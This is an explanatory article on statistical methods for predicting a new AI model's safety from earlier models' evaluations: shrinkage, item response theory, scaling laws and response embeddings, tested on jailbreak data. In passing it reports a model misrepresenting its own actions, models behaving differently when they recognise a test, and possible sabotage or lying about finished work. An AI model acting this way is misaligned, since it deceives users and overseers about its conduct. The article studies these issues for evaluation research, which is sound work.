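# Can safety predictions from earlier AI models extend to new frontier systems?

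## What it means to predict one model's safety from others

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something that its developer or the public wants to prevent, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user about the work it has done. Evaluators run the model on a set of prompts or tasks, grade the responses and report a rate. They now have these rates for many language models and increasingly use them to predict how a new model will behave before they have tested it fully. These predictions matter most for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, which are also the least likely to resemble the models already tested.

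Drug researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate medicines for children. Few children can or should take part in trials, so the evidence often comes partly from trials in adults. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, reviewed 159 papers on methods for such cases. In their terms, results from a source population support conclusions about a target population if the two are similar in whatever affects the disease and the response to treatment. They add that researchers often extrapolate even when the similarity is incomplete or uncertain. For AI, the source is the reference population, meaning the earlier models whose measured behaviour is used to predict a new model's. The target is usually a single model.

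### The task, and why evaluators take it on

Suppose that evaluators have tested n models. For each model i, they have recorded a set of characteristics, Xᵢ, and a safety outcome, Yᵢ. The characteristics might be scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the name of the developer, or the model's responses to a few probes (test prompts used to compare it with other models). The outcome might be the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a fixed test set that the model complies with. For a new model, n + 1, the evaluators can easily measure Xₙ₊₁ and want to predict Yₙ₊₁.

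Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, pose nearly this problem for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. Their data were 79 model-score pairs, with each score summarising the model's answers to 2,622 prompts. Any predictor has to beat two crude guesses: the average score of all earlier models and the average for models from the same developer.

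A full direct test would make prediction unnecessary, so prediction is useful only when such a test is too expensive or can't cover everything. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of tests on AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools), spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks. Running them eight times to get a reliable figure would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A single agent task can require hundreds of dollars of computation, according to *HiBayES*, the British government's AI Security Institute's announcement of a statistical toolkit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that about ten well-chosen questions can recover a model's score on several safety benchmarks, at 1 to 3% of the full cost.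 Agent tests can be reduced much less, by a factor of 3.5 at best, according to Hugging Face.

Evaluators also have limited time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Helm and colleagues point out that evaluators would have to repeat their work every time a model's weights or standing instructions changed.

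Some outcomes cannot practically be observed before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it will is about one in ten. Records from earlier models that have been in public use for months may be long enough to contain such failures. Evaluators also cannot safely test on live systems whether an unreleased agent leaks data or damages files, because the test could cause that harm.

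### Borrowing strength

Statisticians call it "borrowing strength" when they use data from other cases to improve the estimate for one case. *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) traces the idea to the statistician John Tukey.

Earlier models comply with 6% of harmful requests on average, and their true rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points. A new model complies with 8 requests out of 66, about 12%. With so few requests, the 12% has a sampling error of about 4 points. The new model may really be twice as compliant as its predecessors, or it may have had an unlucky draw of prompts. The standard estimate is a weighted average of the two sources:

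estimate = w × (the new model's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the earlier models' average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the spread between models and σ is the sampling error. The weight is 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, and the estimate is 0.36 × 12 + 0.64 × 6, or about 8.2%. The uncertainty falls from 4 points to 2.4. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. It grows stronger as the model's own data become noisier relative to the spread between models. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) derives this dependence in a more general setting. With sixteen times as many requests, the sampling error would be 1 point, the weight 0.9 and the estimate 11.4%. Helm and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models, where the fitted weight on a model's own answers averaged 17% with one response and 84% with fifty.

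Whether 8.2% is a better estimate than 12% depends on where the new model comes from. Shrinkage lowers the expected squared error whenever the model's true rate lies within √(σ² + 2τ²) of the average, which is 5.8 points here. If the model belongs to the same bell-shaped population as the others, it has about a 95% chance of lying that close, so the evaluator should shrink. But if the new model is of a different kind and its true rate is 20%, the formula will return about 11% on average, with an upper 95% limit near 16%. A release rule that caps the estimate at 15% would then usually allow the model's release, although the model's own test results, taken alone, would usually have blocked it. In that case, borrowing from the other models hides the risk and also narrows the reported margin of error.

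Ghosh and colleagues prove that shrinkage estimates have a smaller total error than separate averages, but they add up the error over all the groups and assume that the groups' true values come from a common distribution. Their result doesn't guarantee a smaller error for the one model an evaluator is worried about.

### What "belonging to the population" means

The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the models, including the new one, would not change the joint probabilities of their characteristics and outcomes. Suppose a developer trains 21 copies of a chat model by the same recipe, varying only the random starting point, and tests 20 of them. Nothing distinguishes the untested copy from the others, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of having the highest failure rate. Conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to construct an interval with a stated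 coverage, relies on this kind of reasoning. If the 21 models were instead successive releases, each somewhat safer than the last, their order would matter and the 1 in 21 figure would no longer apply to the newest.

Evaluators cannot assume exchangeability just because all the systems are language models. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) treats it as a substantive requirement that researchers must justify from knowledge of the field, and suggests it may be natural when the models come from the same or a similar family. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over cases drawn from the population, not for any one fixed case. This is a problem for frontier models because evaluators single them out for being the most capable so far.

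Span is the range of model characteristics that the reference population covers. If every earlier model solved between 20% and 70% of a set of coding tasks and the new one solves 95%, the records contain no similar case, and any prediction must extrapolate beyond the data. A model can also fall into a gap inside the range. For example, the earlier models may include large models and models with web access, but no large model with web access. The medical counterpart in Wang and colleagues is positivity, the requirement that source and target overlap sufficiently in the characteristics that matter.

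A prediction can still go wrong inside the span, because the population of models changes over time. Under covariate shift, new models have different characteristics (X), but those characteristics relate to behaviour (Y) as before, so P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. For example, if most earlier models were small and most new ones are large, but models of any given size comply with harmful requests as often as they used to, the average compliance rate of earlier models would be misleading. A predictor that takes size into account can stay accurate. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. For example, if earlier models with high scores on a refusal benchmark gave few harmful answers in ordinary use, but newer models recognise the benchmark as a test and refuse mainly there, the same score would now go with more harmful answers in ordinary use.

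*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives both covariate shift and concept shift as reasons why evidence from an evaluation may not carry over to actual use. An evaluator can detect covariate shift from X, which is available for the new model. But concept shift may not show up in X, so detecting it requires measuring outcomes from new models, which the prediction was supposed to make unnecessary.

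### New prompts, new versions and new kinds of model

People say that a safety result "generalises" in several situations that call for different evidence. In the most familiar one, an evaluator has measured how often a model shows a behaviour on a set of prompts and asks whether that rate will hold on other prompts. The evaluator can answer this by testing the same model on more and better-chosen prompts, and doesn't need data from other models.

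In much of their work, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and used its rate of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, per 100,000 responses, and found 35.2. Differences between the test set-up and the live product accounted for most of their largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest error from using older conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. Using older conversations therefore did limited harm in that study, but this does not directly show how well one model's record predicts another's.

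That question is easiest to answer for a new version of a known model. The simplest forecast is that nothing changes, and it is hard to improve on. For 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate than the preceding model's rate did, but it was no better on average. The no-change forecast does worst when the change is large enough to matter. Where the true rate had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Trends across versions also differ between model families. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a set of automated safety tests for agents, newer versions in some families had lower attack success rates, but the size of the improvement varied, so an evaluator cannot use the gain in one family to adjust the forecast for another.

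Regulation already allows developers to rely on similarity between models. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer may skip independent external evaluation of a model for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have already assessed the reference model's risks and found them acceptable, or the reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared. The new model must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known difference that would make it materially more dangerous. It also must not score higher than the reference model on light capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Safety evidence can therefore extend to a model of equal or lesser capability, but not to one that clearly advances the frontier.

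A model may also be of a new kind, meaning that it is more capable than any before it, trained by a new method, or able to act in ways its predecessors could not. No previous version gives an obvious basis for predicting its safety, and it may fall outside the range of the reference population. Williams and colleagues decline to claim that their results hold across step changes in capability. Prediction across models has to deal with both new versions and new kinds, which are hard to tell apart in advance. For example, calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which was numbered as a minor update.

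### The model as the unit of evidence

Each prompt counts as a case when evaluators predict how a model will respond to new prompts, but predicting how a new model will behave makes each model a single case, however many responses they collect from it. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, makes this point about any comparison of several models. Treating responses from one model as independent participants is pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things.

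In the earlier example, evaluators collect 50,000 responses from each of 20 models, enough to know each model's rate to about a tenth of a percentage point. If they treat the million responses as independent, they will calculate a standard error of 0.02 points for the overall average of 6%. But the models' rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of the 20-model average is 3/√20, or 0.67 points, nearly thirty times as large. A 21st model from the same population will typically differ from that average by about 3 points. Another million responses from the same 20 models would hardly change either figure.

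Survey statisticians express the loss as the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of responses per model and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the formula to AI evaluation. In the example, ρ is only about 0.016, but the design effect is about 800, so the million responses give as much information about the average as 1,250 independent ones.

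Even 20 may overstate the number of independent models, because models from one family share training data and methods, and their results are correlated. The regressions in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, therefore give each family its own baseline and rate of improvement with size. Without these terms, the confidence intervals would be too narrow. If 20 models fall into four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the same formula gives a design effect of 3, and the 20 models provide less information than seven independent ones.

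There is no clear cutoff for how many models are enough. Lin suggests about 20 for stable estimates of the variation between models, and would treat results from fewer than five as describing only those models. According to *GYROval*, statistical tests on panels of 11 to 20 models raise false alarms 8 to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Even the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled, against 5,255 test questions, are few compared with the thousands of people in a typical study of human test scores. The OpenAI study draws on about 1.3 million conversations, but they come from four releases in a single series, so it has only four cases for predicting what the next model will do.

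## Predicting from shared traits

An evaluator who has tested 200 models on 5,000 questions has a table of a million answers. Answers to many of the questions are correlated, since a model that refuses one request for malware usually refuses the next. A few numbers per model can therefore reproduce much of the table. A statistical fit infers these numbers from the answers. If an evaluator can estimate a new model's numbers from a handful of responses, the same fit predicts its responses to the remaining questions.

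### Pooling across tasks, models and developers

Hierarchical Bayesian models apply shrinkage at several levels at once. HiBayES, the toolkit from UK AISI, treats evaluation data as repeated attempts at an item, items within a benchmark, benchmarks within a domain such as coding, and domains within a model. One of its worked examples compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Model i gives yᵢⱼₖ correct answers to the nᵢⱼₖ questions of benchmark k in domain j, and

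yᵢⱼₖ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼₖ, pᵢⱼₖ), with logit(pᵢⱼₖ) = sᵢⱼₖ

sᵢⱼₖ ~ Normal(dᵢⱼ, σ₁)

dᵢⱼ ~ Normal(mᵢ, σ₂)

mᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ₃)

The logit of p, log(p / (1 − p)), has no upper or lower limit and is 0 when p is 50%. Each model has a general level mᵢ, which varies around an overall mean μ. Its level in a domain varies around mᵢ, and its level on a benchmark varies around its level in that domain. The three spreads are estimated together with the other parameters, and the smaller a spread is, the more the estimates borrow from each other. If σ₁ is small, for example, a poor result on one coding benchmark also lowers the estimate for the other.

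This structure also keeps a large benchmark from outweighing a small one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain scores. For a test of agents on 165 tasks, UK AISI had to let the success probability vary more from task to task, because models usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt.

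UK AISI mentions predicting an untested model from others by the same developer as a possible extension, but does not fit a developer level. Adding one would take one more line, with mᵢ varying around a developer average v, and v varying around μ with spread σ₄. Suppose the average model complies with 6% of harmful requests, and the spread on the logit scale is 0.4 between developers and 0.3 between models from the same developer. A model from an unfamiliar developer then has a 95% range of about 2% to 15%. If a developer's models average 4% over long records, the range for its next model is about 2% to 7%.

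These ranges depend on the estimated spreads, and data from only a few models give poor estimates. In the two-model example, UK AISI's prior (the assumption made before seeing the data) gives σ₃ a 95% chance of being below 0.2. A forecast for a third model would depend largely on that assumption. The hierarchy also can't distinguish a new model from its siblings until it includes some of the new model's answers.

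### Placing a model by a few answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, makes use of which questions a model has answered as well as how many. Each model m has a trait θ, and each question has a difficulty b. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model,

P(safe response) = logistic(θ − b), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A model whose trait equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of responding safely. A difficult item in a safety test is a request that even fairly cautious models go along with. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the question separates cautious models from compliant ones:

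P(safe response) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed the second parameter, because discrimination varied about tenfold among the questions of each benchmark they examined.

Suppose three harmful requests, calibrated on the reference population, have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 2 each. A new model refuses the two easier ones and complies with the hardest. The evaluator starts by assuming that θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given this assumption and the three answers, the most probable value of θ is about 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.6. The evaluator can use this estimate to predict the model's response to any other request in the calibrated set. For a request with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2, the chance of refusal is logistic(2 × (0.35 − 0.5)), or 43%.

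Another answer is most informative when its outcome is uncertain and the question discriminates well. Its information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the predicted chance of a safe response. Computerised adaptive testing repeatedly picks the question with the most information at the current estimate of θ, records the answer and updates the estimate.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated questions on a random three-quarters of their models, then used them to score the remaining quarter, repeating this over 20 random splits. Ten adaptive questions were enough to estimate the full scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random questions, and the resulting ranking of models correlated with the full ranking at 0.92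 to 0.94. Their 97 to 99% cut in test items comes from these results. With 50 questions, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the saving therefore comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, and careful selection matters mainly when very few questions are used.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found larger savings on some benchmarks and none on others. The study used six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each, and measured how many adaptively chosen questions were needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results on ten held-out models. AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk, needed six questions, a saving of 99.9%. Three other benchmarks allowed savings of 80 to 95%. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, adaptive selection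 had not reached the 0.90 correlation after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that random questions did as well as adaptive ones on HarmBench, which does not fit easily with the gain from adaptive questions that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported. Part of the reason may be that one team judged the order of the models and the other mainly the error in their scores. The score matters more for a release decision, because a new model can be ranked correctly even when the forecast of its failure rate is badly wrong.

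Researchers also disagree about what θ means. *Position* (2025), which calls for AI evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different values of θ. For example, suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 0.5 and 2. A model that responds safely only to the question with discrimination 2 gets a θ of about 0.37, and a model that responds safely only to the other gets about −0.37, though both have a safety score of 50%. Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by converting θ back into a predicted benchmark score, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with a regression fitted on the calibration models.

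### How many safety traits there are

A single θ per model is enough only if one trait lies behind all the questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate trait for each of their eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis to look for a smaller set of traits that would explain the correlations among the eight. Of their 192 models, 134 had complete enough results for this step. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

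The largest factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests, is at the other, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The truthfulness factor covers TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The third factor, contextual harm, combines AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests, with a health benchmark. A fixed 25-question test for each factor reproduced the rankings of held-out models with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Together, the three tests made up less than 2% of the suite.

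Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm. The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as robust.

An evaluator who ignores this structure can predict a meaningless average. If a summary score adds together HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, stricter refusal raises the first two scores and lowers the third. Twenty-five adaptive questions predicted models' ranking on this summary score with a correlation of only 0.79. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three scores rose with stricter refusal, the correlation was 0.96.

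### Too few models for too many questions

Unlike most exams for people, AI benchmarks have far more questions than test-takers, and the models tested often cluster by family instead of following a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks to see how much this affects item response theory estimates. Classical estimation methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks, while faster ones could produce unreliable rankings and question parameters when the set of models was small or far from normally distributed.

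The fit can fail when the panel of models is small. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a two-parameter fit to 15 models did not converge, and its trait estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. The usual recommendation for human exams is at least 200 test-takers.

Computing time is the easier problem to solve. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) describes an estimator that runs up to 200 times faster than competing methods, with comparable or better accuracy. A faster estimator doesn't fix the shortage of models, however. To address that, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used regularisation, in which priors pull extreme question parameters toward ordinary values. They tested it by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. Without the priors, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench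 questions in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. With the priors they kept 68%, and on HarmBench the figure rose from 38% to 76%. Even with the priors, roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination disappeared between two halves of the same collection.

Another remedy is to extract more information from each answer. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) reports useful estimates of question parameters from only five models, made by using which wrong option each model chose. This method relies on multiple-choice questions, but most of the safety benchmarks here use free-text responses and record only whether each response was safe.

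Near-duplicate models further reduce the effective size of the panel. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a widely used knowledge test, found that its 1,000 models included 869 distinct ones and only 50 combinations of base family and size. It reports that this redundancy does little harm to estimates of question difficulty. But in the safety study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, four developers supplied 88 of the models, so a model held out at random will often have close relatives in the calibration set. A frontier model trained by a new method may have none, so predictions for it could be less accurate than the held-out results suggest.

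### From capabilities to scores on other tests

Item response theory predicts answers to questions that earlier models have already taken. Predicting results on a different kind of test from a few general traits is the idea behind observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and need a separate curve for each family. Ruan and colleagues replaced computation with a capability vector S, a short list of numbers that they calculated from standard benchmarks. For model m, benchmark i and a target test with error rate E,

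Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ

Eₘ ≈ h × logistic(β · Sₘ + α)

In the first line, each benchmark result B is a weighted sum of the capabilities. In the second, β holds the weight of each capability for the target test, α shifts the curve, and h, which lies between 0.8 and 1, is the error rate of the weakest models. Within a family, S rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability, but the same curve relates S to E in all of them. An evaluator can therefore fit β and α on earlier models from many families, calculate S for a new model from its benchmark results, and use the curve to forecast E.

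To find S, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which models differ most. In 77 models from 21 families, three components covered about 97% of the variation in benchmark results, and one alone covered nearly 80%. They then fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and predicted the other 30. The predictions were accurate even on tasks where other researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly with scale. On two benchmarks for agents, weaker models were enough to predict GPT-4's results. The curves also held for 20 models released in the few months after Ruan and colleagues published them, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

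Researchers disagree about what the dominant component measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance and rose with the number of parameters. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the correlation, but much of it remained.

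A stand-in for size can still predict well, as long as size keeps the same relation to the outcome. Kearns proposed an alternative in which size influences the capabilities and each benchmark has its own error term, whereas principal component analysis treats all the variation as real capability. Each method was fitted to the lowest 80% of scores on a task and used to predict the highest 20%. The alternative had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. It did better than the observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounted for about 70% of the gap. The objection to reading the components as capabilities is therefore better supported than the claim that the alternative predicts more accurately.

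Kearns also doubts that language models form a stable population the way people do, partly because developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests.

### What a new model can change

All these methods assume that the traits that distinguished earlier models are enough to predict the new model's behavior. The fit returns a value of θ or S for any set of answers, even if the new model differs from its predecessors in a way that no question measures. Tests for anomalous response patterns can catch some misfits, but they will miss a model whose answers to the old questions look ordinary.

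Questions also have to stay as difficult for the new model as they were for earlier ones. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that question parameters are not fixed and depend on which models took the test. Suppose the new model in the earlier example had seen the hardest of the three requests during training and learned to refuse it. Its θ would rise from 0.35 to about 1.1, and its predicted chance of refusing the unseen request would rise from 43% to 77%, even if its behaviour on that request had not changed. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this problem, and a ten-question test has few other questions to offset the error.

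Both safety studies discard questions that drew the same response from every earlier model, and Spagliardi and colleagues also drop those with very little variation. This makes sense for comparing the earlier models, since such questions don't distinguish between them. But requests that every earlier model refused are a good place to look for new kinds of failure, and an adaptive test built this way will never include them.

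The curve from traits to behaviour must also continue smoothly past the most capable model in the reference population. Suppose failure rates were 16%, 8% and 4% at capability levels 1, 2 and 3. A logistic curve through these points predicts about 0.9% at level 5. If the true rate levels off at 3%, the forecast is too low by a factor of more than three, and the earlier data would not have revealed the error. The formula of Ruan and colleagues has no floor above zero, so it predicts that any failure that declines with capability will keep declining towards zero. That may be reasonable for arithmetic errors, but a developer's choices about refusal give no reason to expect the failure rate to keep falling.

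Even capability predictions become less accurate when extrapolated. In Kearns's experiment, the average squared error of the observational scaling laws rose from 0.91 on the scores used for fitting to 1.47 on the top fifth of scores. The error of predictions based on size alone rose from 1.70 to 3.56. All the models came from a single public leaderboard and were tested on the same tasks.

### Separating safety from capability

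A safety trait adds little to a forecast if it only measures capability, and some benchmarks make the two hard to separate. WMDP-Bio, one of the six benchmarks used by Spagliardi and colleagues, consists of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. It counts correct answers as unsafe, so a higher "safety" trait on this test simply reflects less knowledge of biology. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA among the benchmarks from which they calculate capabilities, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use it to define a safety factor. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no general capability benchmarks, so it cannot show how much of truthfulness is capability.

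Refusal strictness looks more distinct from general capability. Across models, results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated with results on OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning that models which refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones. Better recognition of harm could improve both results, so strictness seems to reflect mainly where developers have set the threshold for refusing. They can move that threshold between releases without changing the model's capability, so a capability forecast would be of little use for predicting strictness.

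A more direct check would adapt Kearns's adjustment for model size. Evaluators could predict each safety score from the capability vector, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and see whether the remainders still correlated across safety benchmarks. The capability vector is more useful than size because developers of closed models often do not publish parameter counts. If the correlations disappeared, the supposed safety traits would add nothing to the capability forecast.

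### Why refusals need not predict sabotage or deception

A model commits sabotage when it deliberately damages work it appears to be doing, for example by hiding a flaw in code. It can do this even if it refuses every harmful request from a user. The eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used collect one short text response per prompt, and none gives the model a long task to undermine. Their truthfulness factor cannot replace a test of deception either, because a model can repeat a popular misconception without intending to deceive, or answer every factual question correctly and still lie about whether it has finished a task.

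The limitation is also mathematical. If the chance of sabotage depends on a trait u that has no effect on refusals and is unrelated to refusal strictness, no set of refusal questions, however large or well chosen, will reduce the uncertainty about u. The three factors explain 77% of the variance in scores on the eight benchmarks, but this puts no limit on how much models may differ in ways those benchmarks don't measure.

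If refusal strictness is correlated with a tendency to sabotage, it helps predict sabotage, but less than the correlation may suggest. Suppose the correlation were 0.65, the same as between refusal strictness and contextual harm. Knowing a model's strictness exactly would then explain 42% (0.65²) of the variance in the tendency to sabotage, and would reduce the standard deviation of the forecast by only about a quarter. At a correlation of 0.01, like that between refusal strictness and truthfulness, the reduction would be practically zero. Evaluators can find the actual correlation only by measuring both refusals and sabotage in the same set of models.

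## Predicting from how similarly models respond

Item response theory reduces each response to a mark, such as safe or unsafe, and ignores the text, so a one-line refusal may count the same as one that gives reasons and suggests an alternative. The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) uses such differences to give each model a position, so that models with similar responses to a common set of probes are close together. An evaluator can then predict a new model's failure rate from those of its neighbours. The method needs only the responses, so outsiders can apply it to models whose weights are secret.

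### From responses to coordinates

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, set out the procedure. The evaluator puts m probes to each of n models, and may repeat each probe several times. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists, converts every response into a vector. The evaluator averages the vectors from repeated runs to get x̄ᵢ(q), the average response of model i to probe q. The distance between models i and j is then

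Dᵢⱼ = √[ (1/m) Σ ‖x̄ᵢ(q) − x̄ⱼ(q)‖² ]

where the sum runs over the m probes and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.

Eighty models have 3,160 such distances. Multidimensional scaling turns them into a few coordinates per model, much as you could draw a map from a table of distances between towns. The classical version squares the distances, centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero, and multiplies it by −½. The coordinates are the leading eigenvectors of the result, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) treats each model's coordinates as data about the model as a whole, so ordinary statistical methods apply.

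Suppose an evaluator has tested models A, B and C and wants a forecast for a new model, N. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses two probes and an embedding that gives one number per response instead of hundreds or thousands.

| Model | Response to probe 1 | Response to probe 2 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4% |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| C | 9 | 7 | 40% |
| N | 3 | 3 | unknown |

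The distance from N to A is √[(1² + 1²)/2] = 1. The distance from N to B is also 1, but the distance to C is 5.1. Averaging the two nearest models gives a forecast of 6%, while averaging all three would give about 17%.

Reducing these distances to one coordinate puts A at −2.1, N at −1.1, B at −0.9 and C at 4.0. That coordinate keeps about 97% of the variation, but it makes N look much closer to B than to A. A forecast from the nearest model would therefore be 8%, even though N is equally close to A and B in the full table.

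An average of neighbours also can't exceed the highest rate among them. If N complied with 70% of harmful requests, no choice of neighbours would produce a forecast above 40%. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, acknowledge this limit for models that substantially outperform all earlier ones. They reply that most evaluators are testing less advanced models or checking that a modification has done no damage. Their reply is reasonable for routine testing, but it leaves out frontier models. A linear regression on the coordinates, which they use in their main experiments, can predict values outside the observed range, but only by assuming that the same straight line continues there.

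### The jailbreak study

Helm and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, using 82 models from 24 providers. Their 2,622 probes came from MultiBreak, a collection of attacks that span several turns of conversation. They sent only the last turn of each attack, as a single prompt, and collected one response per model. Three models returned too many technical errors, which left 79 for prediction.

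Two judges measured the attack success rate. A keyword judge counted a response as a successful attack if it had at least 10 characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. The other judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, assessed whether responses to 493 of the prompts gave substantive help with the harmful request. The average success rate was 51% according to the keyword judge and 23% according to GPT-4o-mini. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, but their rates for the same model differed by 29 percentage points on average. An evaluator could therefore predict the keyword rate accurately and still be far from the rate of real help with harmful requests. The keyword rate also includes 254 harmless control prompts, about a tenth of the total, and answering those is not a safety failure.

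In each of 200 trials, Helm and colleagues randomly split the 79 models into 50 for training and 29 for testing. They drew a small random set of probes, placed the test models by their responses to those probes, and predicted each test model's success rate on the full set. They compared DKPS with the test model's own success rate on the sampled probes, and with an "ensemble", a weighted average of those two predictions. The baselines were the overall average and the same-provider average.

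With five probes, the ensemble's average error was 5.2 percentage points lower than the error from using the model's own rate as the prediction. The difference fell to 2.4 points with ten probes and 0.3 with fifty. By the fifth probe, all the methods beat the overall average, and the ensemble also beat the same-provider average. Under the keyword judge, the ensemble beat the same-provider average after one probe.

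The study also measured how well each method could pick out the quarter of models with the highest success rates. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. With five probes under the keyword judge, DKPS scored 0.67 and the model's own rate scored 0.59. The ensemble reached 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with fifty.

Reaching a score of 0.94 with 98% fewer probes is a large saving, but at that sample size most of it comes from sampling fewer probes and little from the other models. The money saved is also small for tests of this kind. A later part of the study made about 1.5 million calls for about $1,000. At that average price, a full run of 2,622 probes would cost under $2, though larger models cost more. Neighbours would be more valuable on expensive agent tasks, where an evaluator may be able to afford only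 five tasks, but the study did not test any tasks of that kind.

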